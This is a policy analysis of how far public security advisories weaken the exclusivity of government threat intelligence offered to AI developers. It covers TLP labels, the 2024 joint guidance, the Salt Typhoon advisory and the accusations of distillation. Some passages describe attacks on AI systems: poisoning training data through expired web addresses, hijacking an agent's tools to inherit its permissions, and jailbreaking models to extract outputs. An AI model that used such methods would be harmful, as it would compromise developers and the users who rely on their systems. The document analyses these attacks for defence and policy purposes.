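# How far public security advisories limit the exclusivity of threat intelligence for AI developers

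## What would make government threat intelligence an exclusive benefit?

Threat intelligence is information about who is attacking, how, with what tools and against whom, in a form that helps a defender act. Governments hold a good deal of it because their intelligence agencies intercept communications, recruit informants and get inside the networks of foreign hacking groups. Companies that build advanced AI have reason to want it. Their most valuable possession is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns in a blog post that the Chinese Communist Party could steal the most advanced American models and rapidly adapt them to its own ends. It adds that even developing the option to secure some weights against such attackers could take years.

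Private firms sell threat intelligence, but states have some that is not for sale. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, government agencies have offensive capabilities and threat intelligence that private security teams lack. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on AI governance institutions, says companies may eventually have to ask their own state's intelligence and security agencies for advice and support, especially if they want to withstand another state.

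That need gives governments something to bargain with. Suppose several AI developers sign a safety agreement that obliges them to test their models at length before release, and one competitor refuses. Only the signatories bear the cost of the testing. A government that wants the agreement to last could secretly brief the signatories, but not the holdout, on the hackers and spies who target AI companies. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how to govern AI systems that companies use internally, describes a broader version of the idea, in which companies that work with governments on safety and security could get dedicated threat assessment teams, specialised training, physical protection for data centres and priority response during security incidents, along with help with energy, land and permits.

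Some people want agencies to talk to AI companies for security reasons rather than to reward them. CSET argues that sharing threat intelligence would serve both the companies and national security, and doesn't make it conditional on joining anything. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a 2026 executive order, likewise makes it American policy to work with the private sector to harden information systems against external threats. Sharing for security means trying to warn every company at risk, which conflicts with limiting warnings to members as a reward.

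### Public goods and club goods

Economists sort goods by whether one person's use of a good leaves less for others and whether the supplier can stop people from using it. A sandwich is a private good because eating it leaves none for others and its owner can refuse to share it. National defence is the standard example of a public good because an army that protects one household in a town also protects the neighbours, whether or not they paid.

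Most goods are neither purely private nor purely public. The American economist James Buchanan set out to close the gap between the two categories in his 1965 paper *An Economic Theory of Clubs*. He observed that people in low- and middle-income communities organise shared swimming pools, while richer people own their own. A shared pool works because many people can swim at once and a fence keeps out anyone who has not paid. Marciano (2021), in *James Buchanan*, a history of the idea, gives the modern definition of a club good as one that, like a public good, is not used up by one member's use, but that the group can limit to those who pay. Economists call a good excludable when its supplier can withhold it in this way. A FindLaw encyclopedia entry defines a club good as a public good that becomes excludable. A club good can also become public, as when a pool's fence is removed and anyone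 in town can swim.

Buchanan's clubs can also become crowded. The Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) explains that the members of a swimming club must decide how big a pool to build and how many people to admit, and that each decision depends on the other. More members make the pool cheaper for everyone but also fuller. Some economists reserve the term "club good" for things that crowd like this. Threat intelligence does so only in an unusual way. A hundred companies can read the same warning without getting in each other's way, but each extra reader makes it more likely that the attacker will hear of it and change tools. An agency therefore has a reason to keep the readership small even if it doesn't want to reward anyone.

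Even when a benefit is restricted to members, its value depends on what it adds to what everyone can get for free. If a town opens a free pool next to a private swimming club, the club's members are then paying only for the difference between the two pools, perhaps warmer water or longer hours. Security agencies brief some companies in private, but they also publish warnings about attackers and general advice, such as the 2024 joint guidance on deploying AI systems securely.

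Information is particularly hard to restrict. An agency can easily share a warning because copying it takes almost no effort and the agency still has it afterward. For the same reasons, a warning stops being exclusive once it is published. Anyone can copy it, and the publisher cannot take it back. Even a holdout developer that has not read the warning may learn its contents from a supplier, a security contractor or a new employee.

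### Guidance, intelligence and hands-on help

Government "security support" includes three things that need to be separated when judging exclusivity, though people often speak of it as one. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes a similar confusion in AI safety. It points out that exchanging knowledge in advance is a different activity from containing an incident that has begun, and that mechanisms which mix the two tend to do neither well.

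Guidance is published advice on protections that apply whoever the attacker is, such as keeping model weights on machines that few employees can reach. Threat intelligence is information about a particular adversary, such as which group is after a developer's weights and how that group operates. Help means people and equipment, such as a government team that arrives after a break-in and finds out what the intruders took.

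Guidance is the easiest of these to share, because it need not reveal how the government got its information. CSET says that some intelligence may be too sensitive to share because it could reveal classified sources or methods, but that agencies can still pass on best practices from their long experience of running secure facilities. Help is the easiest to withhold. A response team working in one company's offices is not working in another's, so help is much closer to a private good than a public one. Most of the security benefits that *AI Behind Closed Doors* lists are help in this sense, and a government could reserve them for members even if it published every warning it had.

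Threat intelligence does not run out when it is shared, so an agency does not have to choose between recipients. The agency can exclude others from the intelligence only while it remains secret.

### Warnings, methods and indicators

Intelligence about attackers also varies in how quickly it becomes outdated. In a hypothetical case, a foreign intelligence service has decided to steal a company's model weights.

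The company's directors would learn from a strategic warning that this service has made AI developers a priority. They could then decide how much to spend on security and which projects to guard most closely, but the engineers would have nothing specific to look for.

Knowledge of the service's usual methods, which security professionals call tactics, techniques and procedures, is more practical. In the invented case, the attackers pose as recruiters, send an engineer a coding test that contains malicious software, steal the engineer's login and copy the weights out in small pieces through an ordinary cloud storage account. A company that knows this can ban outside code from any machine that reaches the weights and cap how much data leaves the building.

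An indicator of compromise is an even narrower kind of information. It is a technical trace of an intrusion, such as the network address that receives the stolen files or the fingerprint of the malicious program (a short code computed from the file's contents). An engineer can search the company's records for it in minutes and learn whether the attackers have already broken in.

Nearly all the benefit of an indicator such as a network address comes from getting it early, because an attacker can rent a new address in an afternoon. Retraining a whole team in new methods takes much longer, and a state may want AI secrets for years. A holdout developer that reads about the fake recruiters a month after its rivals did can therefore still build the same defence, and will probably still face the same trick, unless the attackers broke in during that month.

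### The ladder from secret to public

Between a secret file and a public web page lie several intermediate stages, and each comes with its own rule about who may read.

Classified information is the most exclusive kind of government threat intelligence. In the United States, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), an executive order, sets a uniform system for classifying, safeguarding and declassifying national security information. According to The IT Law Wiki's summary of the order, a person generally has to show the agency that they are eligible, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know. A need to know means that the person's work requires that particular information, so eligibility alone is not enough. The vetting can extend to finances, drug habits and sexual preferences, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT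 for AI*. These rules strongly exclude outsiders, and they also restrict what people with access can do with the information. A company's head of security might hear in a classified briefing that spies have a foothold at the company's cloud supplier, but have no right to tell the engineers who manage the account.

Tear lines are meant to ease this problem. A tear line is a portion of a classified report rewritten so that it can be shared at a lower classification. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, set the American rules in its 2012 directive *Tearline Production and Dissemination*. Tear lines must give the substance of the report without identifying sensitive sources, methods or operations. Agencies must answer routine requests for tear lines within about seven days and urgent requests within 24 hours.

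The directive only partly supports keeping intelligence exclusive. It lets writers leave out whole categories of material, including counterintelligence information and anything a foreign government supplied on restrictive terms. An AI company worried about spies on its own staff would want that sort of material. But the directive also calls for tear lines written for the "broadest possible readership" that law and the protection of sources allow. It requires an unclassified tear line whenever unevaluated threat information identifies specific American persons, domestic targets, places or methods of attack. Much of the directive is about terrorism, but the wording of this rule is not limited to it. The rule applies whether or not the target has joined an agreement.

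Unclassified information can still have a restricted readership. The usual tool for this is the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that set how widely recipients may share information. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, maintains the standard. The table lists the TLP labels below the classified stages, with what each would mean for a holdout developer.

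| Stage | Who may receive it | Does a holdout developer get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Classified report | People with access rights and a need to know | Only if its own staff qualify |
| Tear line | Depends on the new marking, which may be a lower classification or none | Sometimes |
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only, such as those present at a meeting | No |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's organisation | No |
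| TLP:AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients, if they need to know | Only as a client of a recipient |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | Probably |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Yes |

How well a sharing label keeps intelligence within a club depends on its exact definition. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* says that when a sender of TLP:GREEN material does not define the "community", recipients should assume it means the whole cybersecurity community, which almost certainly includes a holdout's security team. TLP:RED is too narrow, because recipients may not share the material even with their own colleagues. TLP:AMBER comes closest to limiting material to members, because FIRST allows an "organisation" to be as broad as the whole membership of an information-sharing body. The *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) from CISA, the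 American civilian cybersecurity agency, says that if a source sends TLP:AMBER material to a formal sharing group, the group's managers may pass it to the members, but ordinary members may not circulate it among themselves on their own initiative.

The protocol's limits on sharing are weaker than those on classified information. INCIBE's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, states that the protocol does not apply to classified information, and CISA's guide warns that the labels are not legally binding. A company that ignores a label risks damaging its reputation and losing future invitations to receive intelligence. The guide also allows a government security team to use TLP:AMBER+STRICT information to protect outside organisations, provided it does not show them the document. This weakens exclusivity because a holdout could be safer thanks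 to a warning it never saw.

### What a member learns that an outsider does not

A briefing's value as a reward depends on what members learn that outsiders don't, or what they learn sooner. In the invented case, an agency briefs the members on 1 March about the fake recruiters, names the foreign service behind them and hands over twelve network addresses. On 22 March it publishes a joint advisory, a public warning signed by several agencies, with the same account of the methods and ten of the addresses. The members therefore get most of the material three weeks early, and only they have the other two addresses and the name of the service. If the attackers strike on 10 March, the early warning may prevent the theft of a member's model weights. If they strike in April, the members' remaining advantage is two addresses that may no longer be in use and a name that engineers can do little with.

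A company that refuses to sign a government-backed safety agreement still has other sources of threat intelligence. It has its own records of attempted break-ins, it can pay a security firm, and it may belong to another information-sharing group. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information, including on potential threat actors, attack vectors and cyber-threat indicators. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the pilot, and the Forum says it is working to bring in other developers. A company outside the government agreement could therefore still hear from its rivals about the fake recruiters. The size of a member's advantage depends on how far closed and open sources overlap.

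## What does the 2024 joint guidance tell an AI developer?

A holdout developer that wants free security advice from governments can start with *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, an eleven-page guide published on 15 April 2024. The AI Security Center of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts foreign communications, led the work. Six other agencies co-wrote the guide: CISA and the FBI in the United States, and the national cybersecurity centres of the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These five countries form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so the agencies presumably had access to a great deal of secret information about foreign hackers. Every page is labelled TLP:CLEAR, which means anyone may read it.

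### Who the agencies wrote it for

The agencies wrote the guide for organisations that use their own premises or a private cloud to run AI systems designed and developed by someone else. This would include a hospital that installs a licensed model on its own servers. The agencies say the guide does not apply to a company that only uses a chatbot on somebody else's servers. The NSA's press release describes the guide as support for a narrower group, defence contractors and the owners of national security systems, but adds that anyone bringing AI into a managed environment could use it (NSA, 2024). A CISA notice, *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely*, also recommends it to organisations that run externally developed systems.

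The guide is mainly for organizations that run AI systems built by someone else, so AI developers are not its main readers. But most developers also run their own models for customers, and protecting a finished model is much the same job whoever trained it. For the earlier stages of design and development, the agencies refer readers to a set of guidelines from 2023.

The first of the guide's three parts covers the computers and networks around the model. The agencies tell readers to make one person accountable for security, to run models inside sealed-off software environments, to use logins that resist phishing, and to assume that an intruder may already be inside. They also want readers to be able to cut every incoming connection to the model in a major incident.

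The second part deals with the model itself. A model file can hide malicious code, so the agencies advise staff to inspect an imported model in a separate zone before running it on the company's network. Staff should also compute a fingerprint of each release to detect tampering, and log the model's inputs and outputs. The last part covers daily operation, including hiring outside experts to try to break in, testing every new version of a model before it goes live, and keeping backups that nobody can alter.

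### How the guide protects model weights

The agencies describe model weights as particularly critical to protect because the weights embody the computing power, data and algorithmic work that went into training. Their main recommendations are specific enough for an engineer to act on.

Under the 2024 joint guidance, only a set of privileged users should have access to the weights, with two-person control and two-person integrity. Rules of this kind require a second authorised person to take part whenever someone opens or changes the weights. A spy who recruits one engineer, or a hacker who steals one engineer's login, still has to get past a second person.

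The agencies also recommend encrypting stored weights and keeping the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys separately from the data they unlock. A thief who copies the disk then can't read the weights without also getting the module to decrypt them. Encryption does much less to protect a model while it is answering customers' questions, because the chips need decrypted weights to compute an answer.

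The guidance recommends isolating the storage itself "aggressively", for example in a protected vault or a highly restricted zone, which is a separate enclave with its own tight controls. The agencies cite Canadian network security requirements from 2021 for the design of such zones, and these were already public. They also suggest disabling unneeded hardware communication features and guarding against emanations, the stray signals that can reveal to a spy what a machine is doing. Guarding against emanations is close to an intelligence agency's own work, but the guidance covers it in only part of a sentence and doesn't say who has tried to spy this way or on whom.

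Finally, a model's API should return only the data that a task requires. An API that returns the model's probabilities for every possible next word gives an outsider far more information about the model than one that returns only the finished text. The agencies' stated purpose is to hinder model inversion, which they later defined in the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) as working backwards from a model's outputs to details of its training data. Returning less data is a weaker defence against a distillation attack, because a rival can train its own model on ordinary answers.

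The agencies make one request that applies directly to developers. An organisation deploying an AI system should require the primary developer to supply a threat model, which is a structured account of how someone might attack the system and what damage would result. The deploying team then uses it to choose protections and look for blind spots. The agencies therefore expect the AI company to know the threats and explain them to its customers, whereas in an intelligence briefing the company would receive that information. To help, they cite two publications by OWASP, an organisation that publishes free material on software security. A holdout could write a respectable threat model from these, but it would have to guess at the likely attackers where its own records and paid sources had no information.

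### Advice without attackers

The guide contains no intelligence about any particular adversary. It names no attacker, hacking group, country or incident, and gives no indicators of compromise. It describes adversaries only in general terms, as malicious actors who have a history of stealing sensitive information and intellectual property and who may now try to take over deployed AI systems. It also tells readers to stay aware of current and emerging threats, which they will have to do with other sources. Its nineteen references are all public and include a Google security framework, a GitHub page and a CSET explainer. When the guide came out, the NSA's cybersecurity director, Dave Luber, said in a press release that the agency was uniquely placed to provide guidance, AI expertise and "advanced threat analysis", but the guide provides only the guidance and not the threat analysis.

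Suppose the targeted company in the invented case of the fake recruiters had followed the guide fully. One engineer's stolen login would not have given access to the weights, and network monitoring might have caught the data leaving in small pieces. General phishing training might have made the engineer a little warier. But the company would have had no particular reason to distrust a recruiter's coding test, and its security team would have had no network address to search for.

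The 2024 joint guidance is good evidence that governments publish advice, but it cannot show that they publish intelligence. Anyone who argues that public material has already removed the value of secret briefings needs to show the latter. A September 2026 advisory, in which the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American models, is evidence that governments do publish intelligence.

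Secret intelligence may have shaped the guide's advice, since an agency can recommend a countermeasure without saying why. The recommendations follow a general American baseline, the Cybersecurity Performance Goals, which CISA and the standards agency NIST drew from frameworks meant to counter the most common and damaging methods of attack. Readers of such advice get some of the benefit of intelligence without seeing any, but they can't tell which recommendations respond to a real campaign and which are routine good practice. The distinction matters most to a company that can't afford to follow every recommendation and has to choose among them.

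Good general protection also makes a warning less valuable. If a developer already protects its model weights with two-person control, a warning that spies are stealing engineers' logins is less urgent for it than for a competitor without that control. To that extent, the public guide reduces what a member would gain from a private briefing, even though the two contain different information.

American lawmakers treat advice and intelligence as separable. The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, describes a government playbook for AI security. Detailed methodologies and intelligence assessments could go into a classified annex, while general guidelines and best practices would go into an unclassified portion for circulation. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601*, which became law in December 2025, could blur that line. It requires the NSA's director to develop guidance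 on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states, and to publish and update it at classified or unclassified levels. The work falls to the AI Security Center, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. If the Center produces a classified edition, the government could withhold some advice, as well as warnings, from a holdout.

### The rest of the series

The agencies built the April 2024 guide on two earlier publications. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led the older one, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, in November 2023, and 23 agencies from 18 countries backed it (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, 2023). The guidelines are closer to a developer's own work than the 2024 guide because they cover design and development as well as deployment and operation. For instance, the NCSC and its partners advise developers to treat weights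 from outside as untrusted code and to compute fingerprints of model files as soon as training ends. They also point out that an attacker may be able to reconstruct what a model does just by querying it. Almost three years later, the American agencies named companies they accused of doing something similar.

The other predecessor is *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2024 paper led by the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence agency. The April guide takes some of its protections from the earlier paper and cites it for phishing-resistant logins and unalterable backups.

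In May 2025 six of the seven agencies (all but Canada's) published the guide to AI data security. It is mainly for organisations that use AI, but parts of it are relevant to anyone who trains a model on material from the internet. It describes poisoning, the insertion of false or malicious material into training data. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses rather than copies of the pages. When the owner of a listed address lets it lapse, an attacker can buy it, change the content, and wait for AI developers to download it. The NSA and its partners estimate that an effective attack would cost roughly $1,000 for many datasets and as little as $60 for some. They also describe how an attacker could edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, so that the edit is copied before an editor notices it, and report that this could poison as much as 6.5% of the encyclopedia.

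That is much more concrete than anything in the 2024 guide, and it effectively describes a method of attack. But the agencies took it from investigations by industry researchers in 2023, and they do not report that anyone has used the method in a real attack. A large developer would most want help with filtering malicious material out of the data for a foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which others build), but the agencies say this is still a matter of best effort and consider it impractical to prescribe precise methods.

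The 2026 guidance shifts to AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending emails or approving payments with little supervision. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published in May, six agencies use invented scenarios to explain the risks. In one, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's permissions, and approves payments without setting off an alert. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

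The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are also candid about how little threat intelligence they have to pass on. They write that intelligence about agents "is still evolving" and that existing public frameworks may miss attacks that only work on agents. They recommend that security practitioners and researchers compile threat information together with governments and the major AI developers. The guide gives no hint that governments hold secret intelligence on attacks against agents. It is at least as likely that the developers know more about these attacks than the agencies do, because the attacks pass through the developers' systems. If so, a briefing would be less valuable to them as a reward.

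A further guide, from July 2026, explains how software makers and online services should work with outside researchers who find flaws in their products. Little of it is specific to AI. *Cybersecurity Agencies Standardize Guidance for Vulnerability Disclosure* (Sivesind, 2026) attributes the guide to CISA, the NSA and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Its value to a holdout is indirect. A company that runs a disclosure programme well will learn about its own weaknesses from outside researchers, without needing any government's permission.

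### The Five Eyes statement of June 2026

On 22 June 2026, the heads of six agencies from the Five Eyes countries warned business leaders in a three-page statement that frontier AI models, the most capable ones, would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence in cyberspace (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026). They expected this within months rather than years. They wrote that AI lowers the barriers for attackers and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation.

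The agencies ask boards and executives to treat cyber risk as their own responsibility and to give their security chiefs authority and resources. They also advise companies to disconnect systems that need not be exposed, install security updates faster, deal with old, unsupported systems, tighten control over who can log in to what, and rehearse their response to a break-in. The agencies concede that these steps are "not new", only more urgent. They also encourage companies to use AI for their own defence.

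The statement offers no evidence for its forecast. It contains no data or incidents, names no models or attackers, and gives no example to support its claim that adversaries already use AI to move faster. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*, a news report published soon afterwards, observed that the agencies cited no secret sources or methods, that outside experts had been giving similar warnings for months, and that the advice had largely not changed in decades. CyberScoop also interpreted the statement as predicting that advanced hacking capabilities would be broadly available to the public within the year, though the statement itself is vaguer.

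This is a strategic warning, and it may rest on classified assessments. If so, the agencies released their conclusion to everyone at once but withheld their reasons, which a private briefing could still give to a board that doubted the warning. Frontier AI developers would probably gain less from such a briefing than a bank or a power company would, because the forecast is about what their own products will soon be able to do, and they can test those products before anyone else.

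### What a large laboratory and a small developer would learn

The biggest laboratories would find little new in the series, partly because they helped to write it. The NCSC thanks seventeen outside organisations for contributing to the 2023 guidelines, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. A laboratory with a serious security team could also draw on detailed work from outside government, such as a 2024 report by the research institute RAND on protecting model weights from a range of attackers, which sets benchmarks for several levels of security. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national programme to reach the highest of those levels, with work on hardware, software and personnel.

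Yet IAPS's *After Mythos*, a set of policy proposals from a think tank, describes most frontier companies as vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals. The advice has been public for years, so ignorance of it is unlikely to be the main reason. The cost of following it and the time it takes are more plausible reasons. The series might be most useful to a large laboratory as support in internal arguments. A security chief who wants two-person control over the weights can show reluctant colleagues that seven agencies recommend it.

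A small developer would learn a good deal more. Suppose a company of twenty people adapts a freely available model for law firms and runs it on its own servers. The agencies wrote their April 2024 guidance for almost exactly this kind of reader. The company may never have considered that a downloaded model could carry malicious code, or that a $60 purchase could corrupt a dataset. The series gives it a free checklist that a consultant would otherwise charge for.

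The checklist is difficult to put into practice. The NCSC and its partners acknowledge that building security in from the start takes "significant resources" throughout a system's life. If only two of the company's engineers can access the weights, two-person control stops work on them whenever one is on holiday. The company would benefit more from hands-on help than from further advice.

A government trying to hold together a safety agreement among frontier developers would be bargaining with the large laboratories. General advice would give them little reason to sign, even if the agencies had kept all of it secret. They would have more reason to sign in exchange for information that the guidance series does not contain, such as which intelligence service is trying to steal their model weights and what methods it is using.

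## What do routine public advisories reveal about attackers?

Security agencies usually publish intelligence about a particular attacker in a joint advisory. For example, CISA (2025) announced one on 27 August 2025 about Salt Typhoon, the security industry's name for Chinese state hackers who broke into telephone and internet companies around the world. The advisory draws on investigations in several countries.

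### The Salt Typhoon advisory

Twenty-three agencies from 13 countries signed NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a 37-page document that anyone may share. The signatories include agencies from all the Five Eyes countries, Germany's foreign intelligence service, Poland's military counterintelligence service and Japan's police. This breadth makes the accusation of Chinese state sponsorship harder to dismiss as American politics, although the agencies don't set out the evidence for it.

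The agencies link the hacking, which goes back to at least 2021, to three Chinese companies: Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong Information Technology and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie Network Technology. They say these firms supply China's army and its Ministry of State Security. They say the motive is data from phone companies, hotels and transport firms, which can help Chinese intelligence follow where its targets go and whom they talk to.

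On the day this attribution comes out, a company's purchasing department can check whether the company or its suppliers deal with the three firms. Its security team can look up what commercial researchers have published under each of the five industry names the agencies list for the group, although the agencies warn that those names may not match their own grouping exactly.

The list of exploited flaws is more immediately useful to engineers. The NSA, CISA and FBI identify five, all in Cisco, Ivanti or Palo Alto Networks equipment that connects a company's network to the internet. All five were already public, and the oldest dates from 2018. The agencies had not seen the group use a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before its maker can fix it. A company can check within hours whether it owns the affected products and install the fixes. A capable state service was therefore having considerable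 success against companies that had not installed published updates, and those companies needed no secret warning to stop it.

Once inside a router, the hackers mostly used its built-in features. In the advisory's case study, they set a router to record traffic on the channel that carries network administrators' logins. They named the recording "mycap", saved it as "tac.pcap" and copied it off the router. The logins in such a recording are encrypted, but in at least one case the router stored the key in an easily reversible form. With the key, the hackers could have read the administrators' passwords and moved on to other machines, but defenders stopped them before they got further.

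The agencies describe how the group kept its access. The hackers added their own addresses to the router's lists of permitted addresses, often list number 20. They opened remote logins on unusual port numbers, usually ending in 22. They also ran tools in a small virtual computer inside some Cisco devices, where monitoring software often doesn't look. An engineer who reads these details can search for all of them the same afternoon.

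The indicators of compromise include about 90 network addresses that the group used between August 2021 and June 2025. The agencies caution that the hackers may have abandoned some of them, and advise defenders to check an address before blocking it. Even abandoned addresses are worth searching for in old records, because a match from 2023 could reveal a break-in that nobody noticed.

The agencies also publish fingerprints of four programs that the hackers used to move stolen files. A fingerprint matches only one exact file, so the hackers can defeat it with a trivial change. The agencies therefore add two rules that search for pieces of text inside the programs, such as the name of the folder where a programmer built one of them. One of these rules needs only five of seven pieces to match, so it can still work after small changes. A third rule checks network traffic for attempts to exploit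 one of the Cisco flaws.

In the hunting instructions, the agencies tell engineers to compare each router's current settings with the last approved version, look for unexplained connections to other networks, and treat a login from one router to another as suspicious. They also warn, clearly on the basis of real cases, that the hackers sometimes take over mail servers or administrators' accounts to find out whether anyone has noticed them. They therefore advise companies to keep their investigation hidden, work out how far the hackers have got, and then, where possible, remove them everywhere at once. A company that blocks one address too early may alert the hackers and lose its best chance of removing them.

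The agencies name no victims. They also admit that they often do not know how the hackers first get in, which they call "a critical information gap". They ask victims for help and want to know, among other things, how the hackers control which traffic a hijacked router collects. Some of what is missing from a public advisory may therefore be missing from the secret files too, in which case a government could not offer it to the members of a safety agreement.

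Some AI developers knew about Salt Typhoon before the advisory came out, and the agencies thank Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others, for contributing to it. But the agencies never mention AI developers as targets, so a developer has to infer the relevance from passages such as the one explaining that the hackers may attack a device whoever owns it, because it could give them a route to somebody else. An AI company that runs the same routers could be attacked this way even if the group has no interest in AI.

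### Newer advisories and lists of exploited flaws

In April 2026, CISA and partners including the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan warned that Chinese groups hide behind networks of hijacked home and office devices, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). One such network had infected more than 200,000 devices. These networks make published IP addresses less useful, because an attack may come from an innocent household's router.

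Another advisory followed in August 2026. The FBI, NSA and Cyber National Mission Force's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes people who build platforms that let other hackers hide their location and attack defence contractors, communications companies, governments and universities. It covers their methods, infrastructure and indicators, and even the abbreviations they use for themselves, which suggests that the agencies know the group fairly well. The advisory does not list AI developers among the targeted sectors, but one with military contracts might reasonably count itself as a defence contractor.

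CISA also publishes the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of software flaws that attackers are already using. The agency adds a flaw only when it has evidence of a real attack, so the list is a good guide to what to fix first. Federal civilian agencies must fix the listed flaws, and any company can use the list too. CISA adds some flaws years after they were identified. Cal Poly's *US CERT Current Activity* (2026), the university's copy of CISA's alerts, records that on 2 June 2026 the agency added a Linux flaw that had received its identifying number in 2022.

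CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities held 1,484 flaws at the end of 2025, including 245 added that year, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries*. By 10 May 2026 it held 1,590, including 31 added in the previous 30 days, according to the dashboard *Vulnerabilities & Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*. One of the newest entries was for a flaw in LiteLLM, a tool that lets programmers use many companies' AI models through a single interface. An AI developer can see from the entry that it should update LiteLLM, but not who exploited the flaw or what they wanted.

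Other organizations besides CISA publish such lists. GCVE, a public database of software flaws, also carries one from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, with 56 entries, and one from the Shadowserver Foundation, with 1,307. Shadowserver finds its entries by running decoy computers around the world and recording how attackers try to break into them. The lists overlap, so adding their totals would count some flaws more than once.

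### What companies publish about attackers

AI developers and other technology companies also publish some of what they learn about attackers. Joyce (2026), the head of Google's threat intelligence group, gave Congress several examples in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* on 4 June 2026. She described criminals who had used an AI model to help find a zero-day and turn it into a working attack, which they planned to use on many victims. Google and the software's maker fixed the flaw first. This was the only confirmed case Google had seen, though Joyce expected that attackers were already using other such attacks.

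Joyce also reported that hackers with suspected links to China had set AI agents to probe technology firms in Asia. The agents mapped a target's systems and switched between tools with little human supervision. Her testimony is more directly useful to AI developers where it covers their suppliers. A criminal group known as TeamPCP claimed to have compromised several popular software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Joyce, the breach could expose the secret keys that companies use to access AI services, which attackers could then use to get into other systems. She said that frontier models were still hard to compromise directly, and that attackers were targeting the libraries and connectors around them.

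A security team couldn't do much with the testimony alone. Joyce didn't name the software with the zero-day or the Asian firms, and she gave no indicators of compromise, though she cited Google blog posts with more detail. Google also sells security services, and a good part of the testimony describes its own tools. This is a reason for some caution about her broader forecasts, such as attackers overwhelming today's defences, but less of a reason to doubt the individual cases.

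A recent report from Anthropic covers 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic matched the methods each account used to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques. The Salt Typhoon advisory uses the same catalogue, so a defender can compare the two. Anthropic concludes that technical skill no longer separates more dangerous attackers from less dangerous ones, and that the ability to coordinate an operation now matters more. The data cover only people whom Anthropic caught using its models to attack others, so they are weak evidence about who is trying to break into Anthropic itself.

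### Distillation warnings for AI developers

Government agencies have publicly warned that AI developers are targets of distillation attacks, but the developers disclosed such attacks first. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of large distillation campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Lawfare notes that Google reported an attack using 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

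On 23 April 2026 the White House's science office sent a memorandum to the heads of federal departments and agencies, as Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* records. It accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection and of jailbreaking models, which means using carefully designed prompts to get around their restrictions. The accusation, as Lawfare quotes it, names no company and contains nothing that an engineer could search for. The memo's promises to share information about the attacks and help companies coordinate against them, among others, were more useful, but they left Lawfare's writers "underwhelmed".

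The day before the memo, a House committee had advanced a more public approach, a bill that would create a public list of those responsible for distillation attacks and allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. If the bill became law, everyone, including a holdout developer, could read the government's accusations.

The agencies published much more in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It also lists the American models they allegedly distilled and the skills they wanted. It lists 18 models for Moonshot AI alone, including Claude Fable 5, whose answers the company allegedly used to train its Kimi K3.

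The agencies explain how the companies hide their activity. They buy access through "transfer stations", a grey market of resellers that disguises where requests come from. They share premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and their software automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

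Developers can act on much of this right away because they already hold the account records. The agencies advise them to look for subscriptions with unusually heavy use and new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately. They also suggest giving suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them. SecureWorld points out that an honest business customer or a researcher running a large test could show the same signs and would then unknowingly get worse answers.

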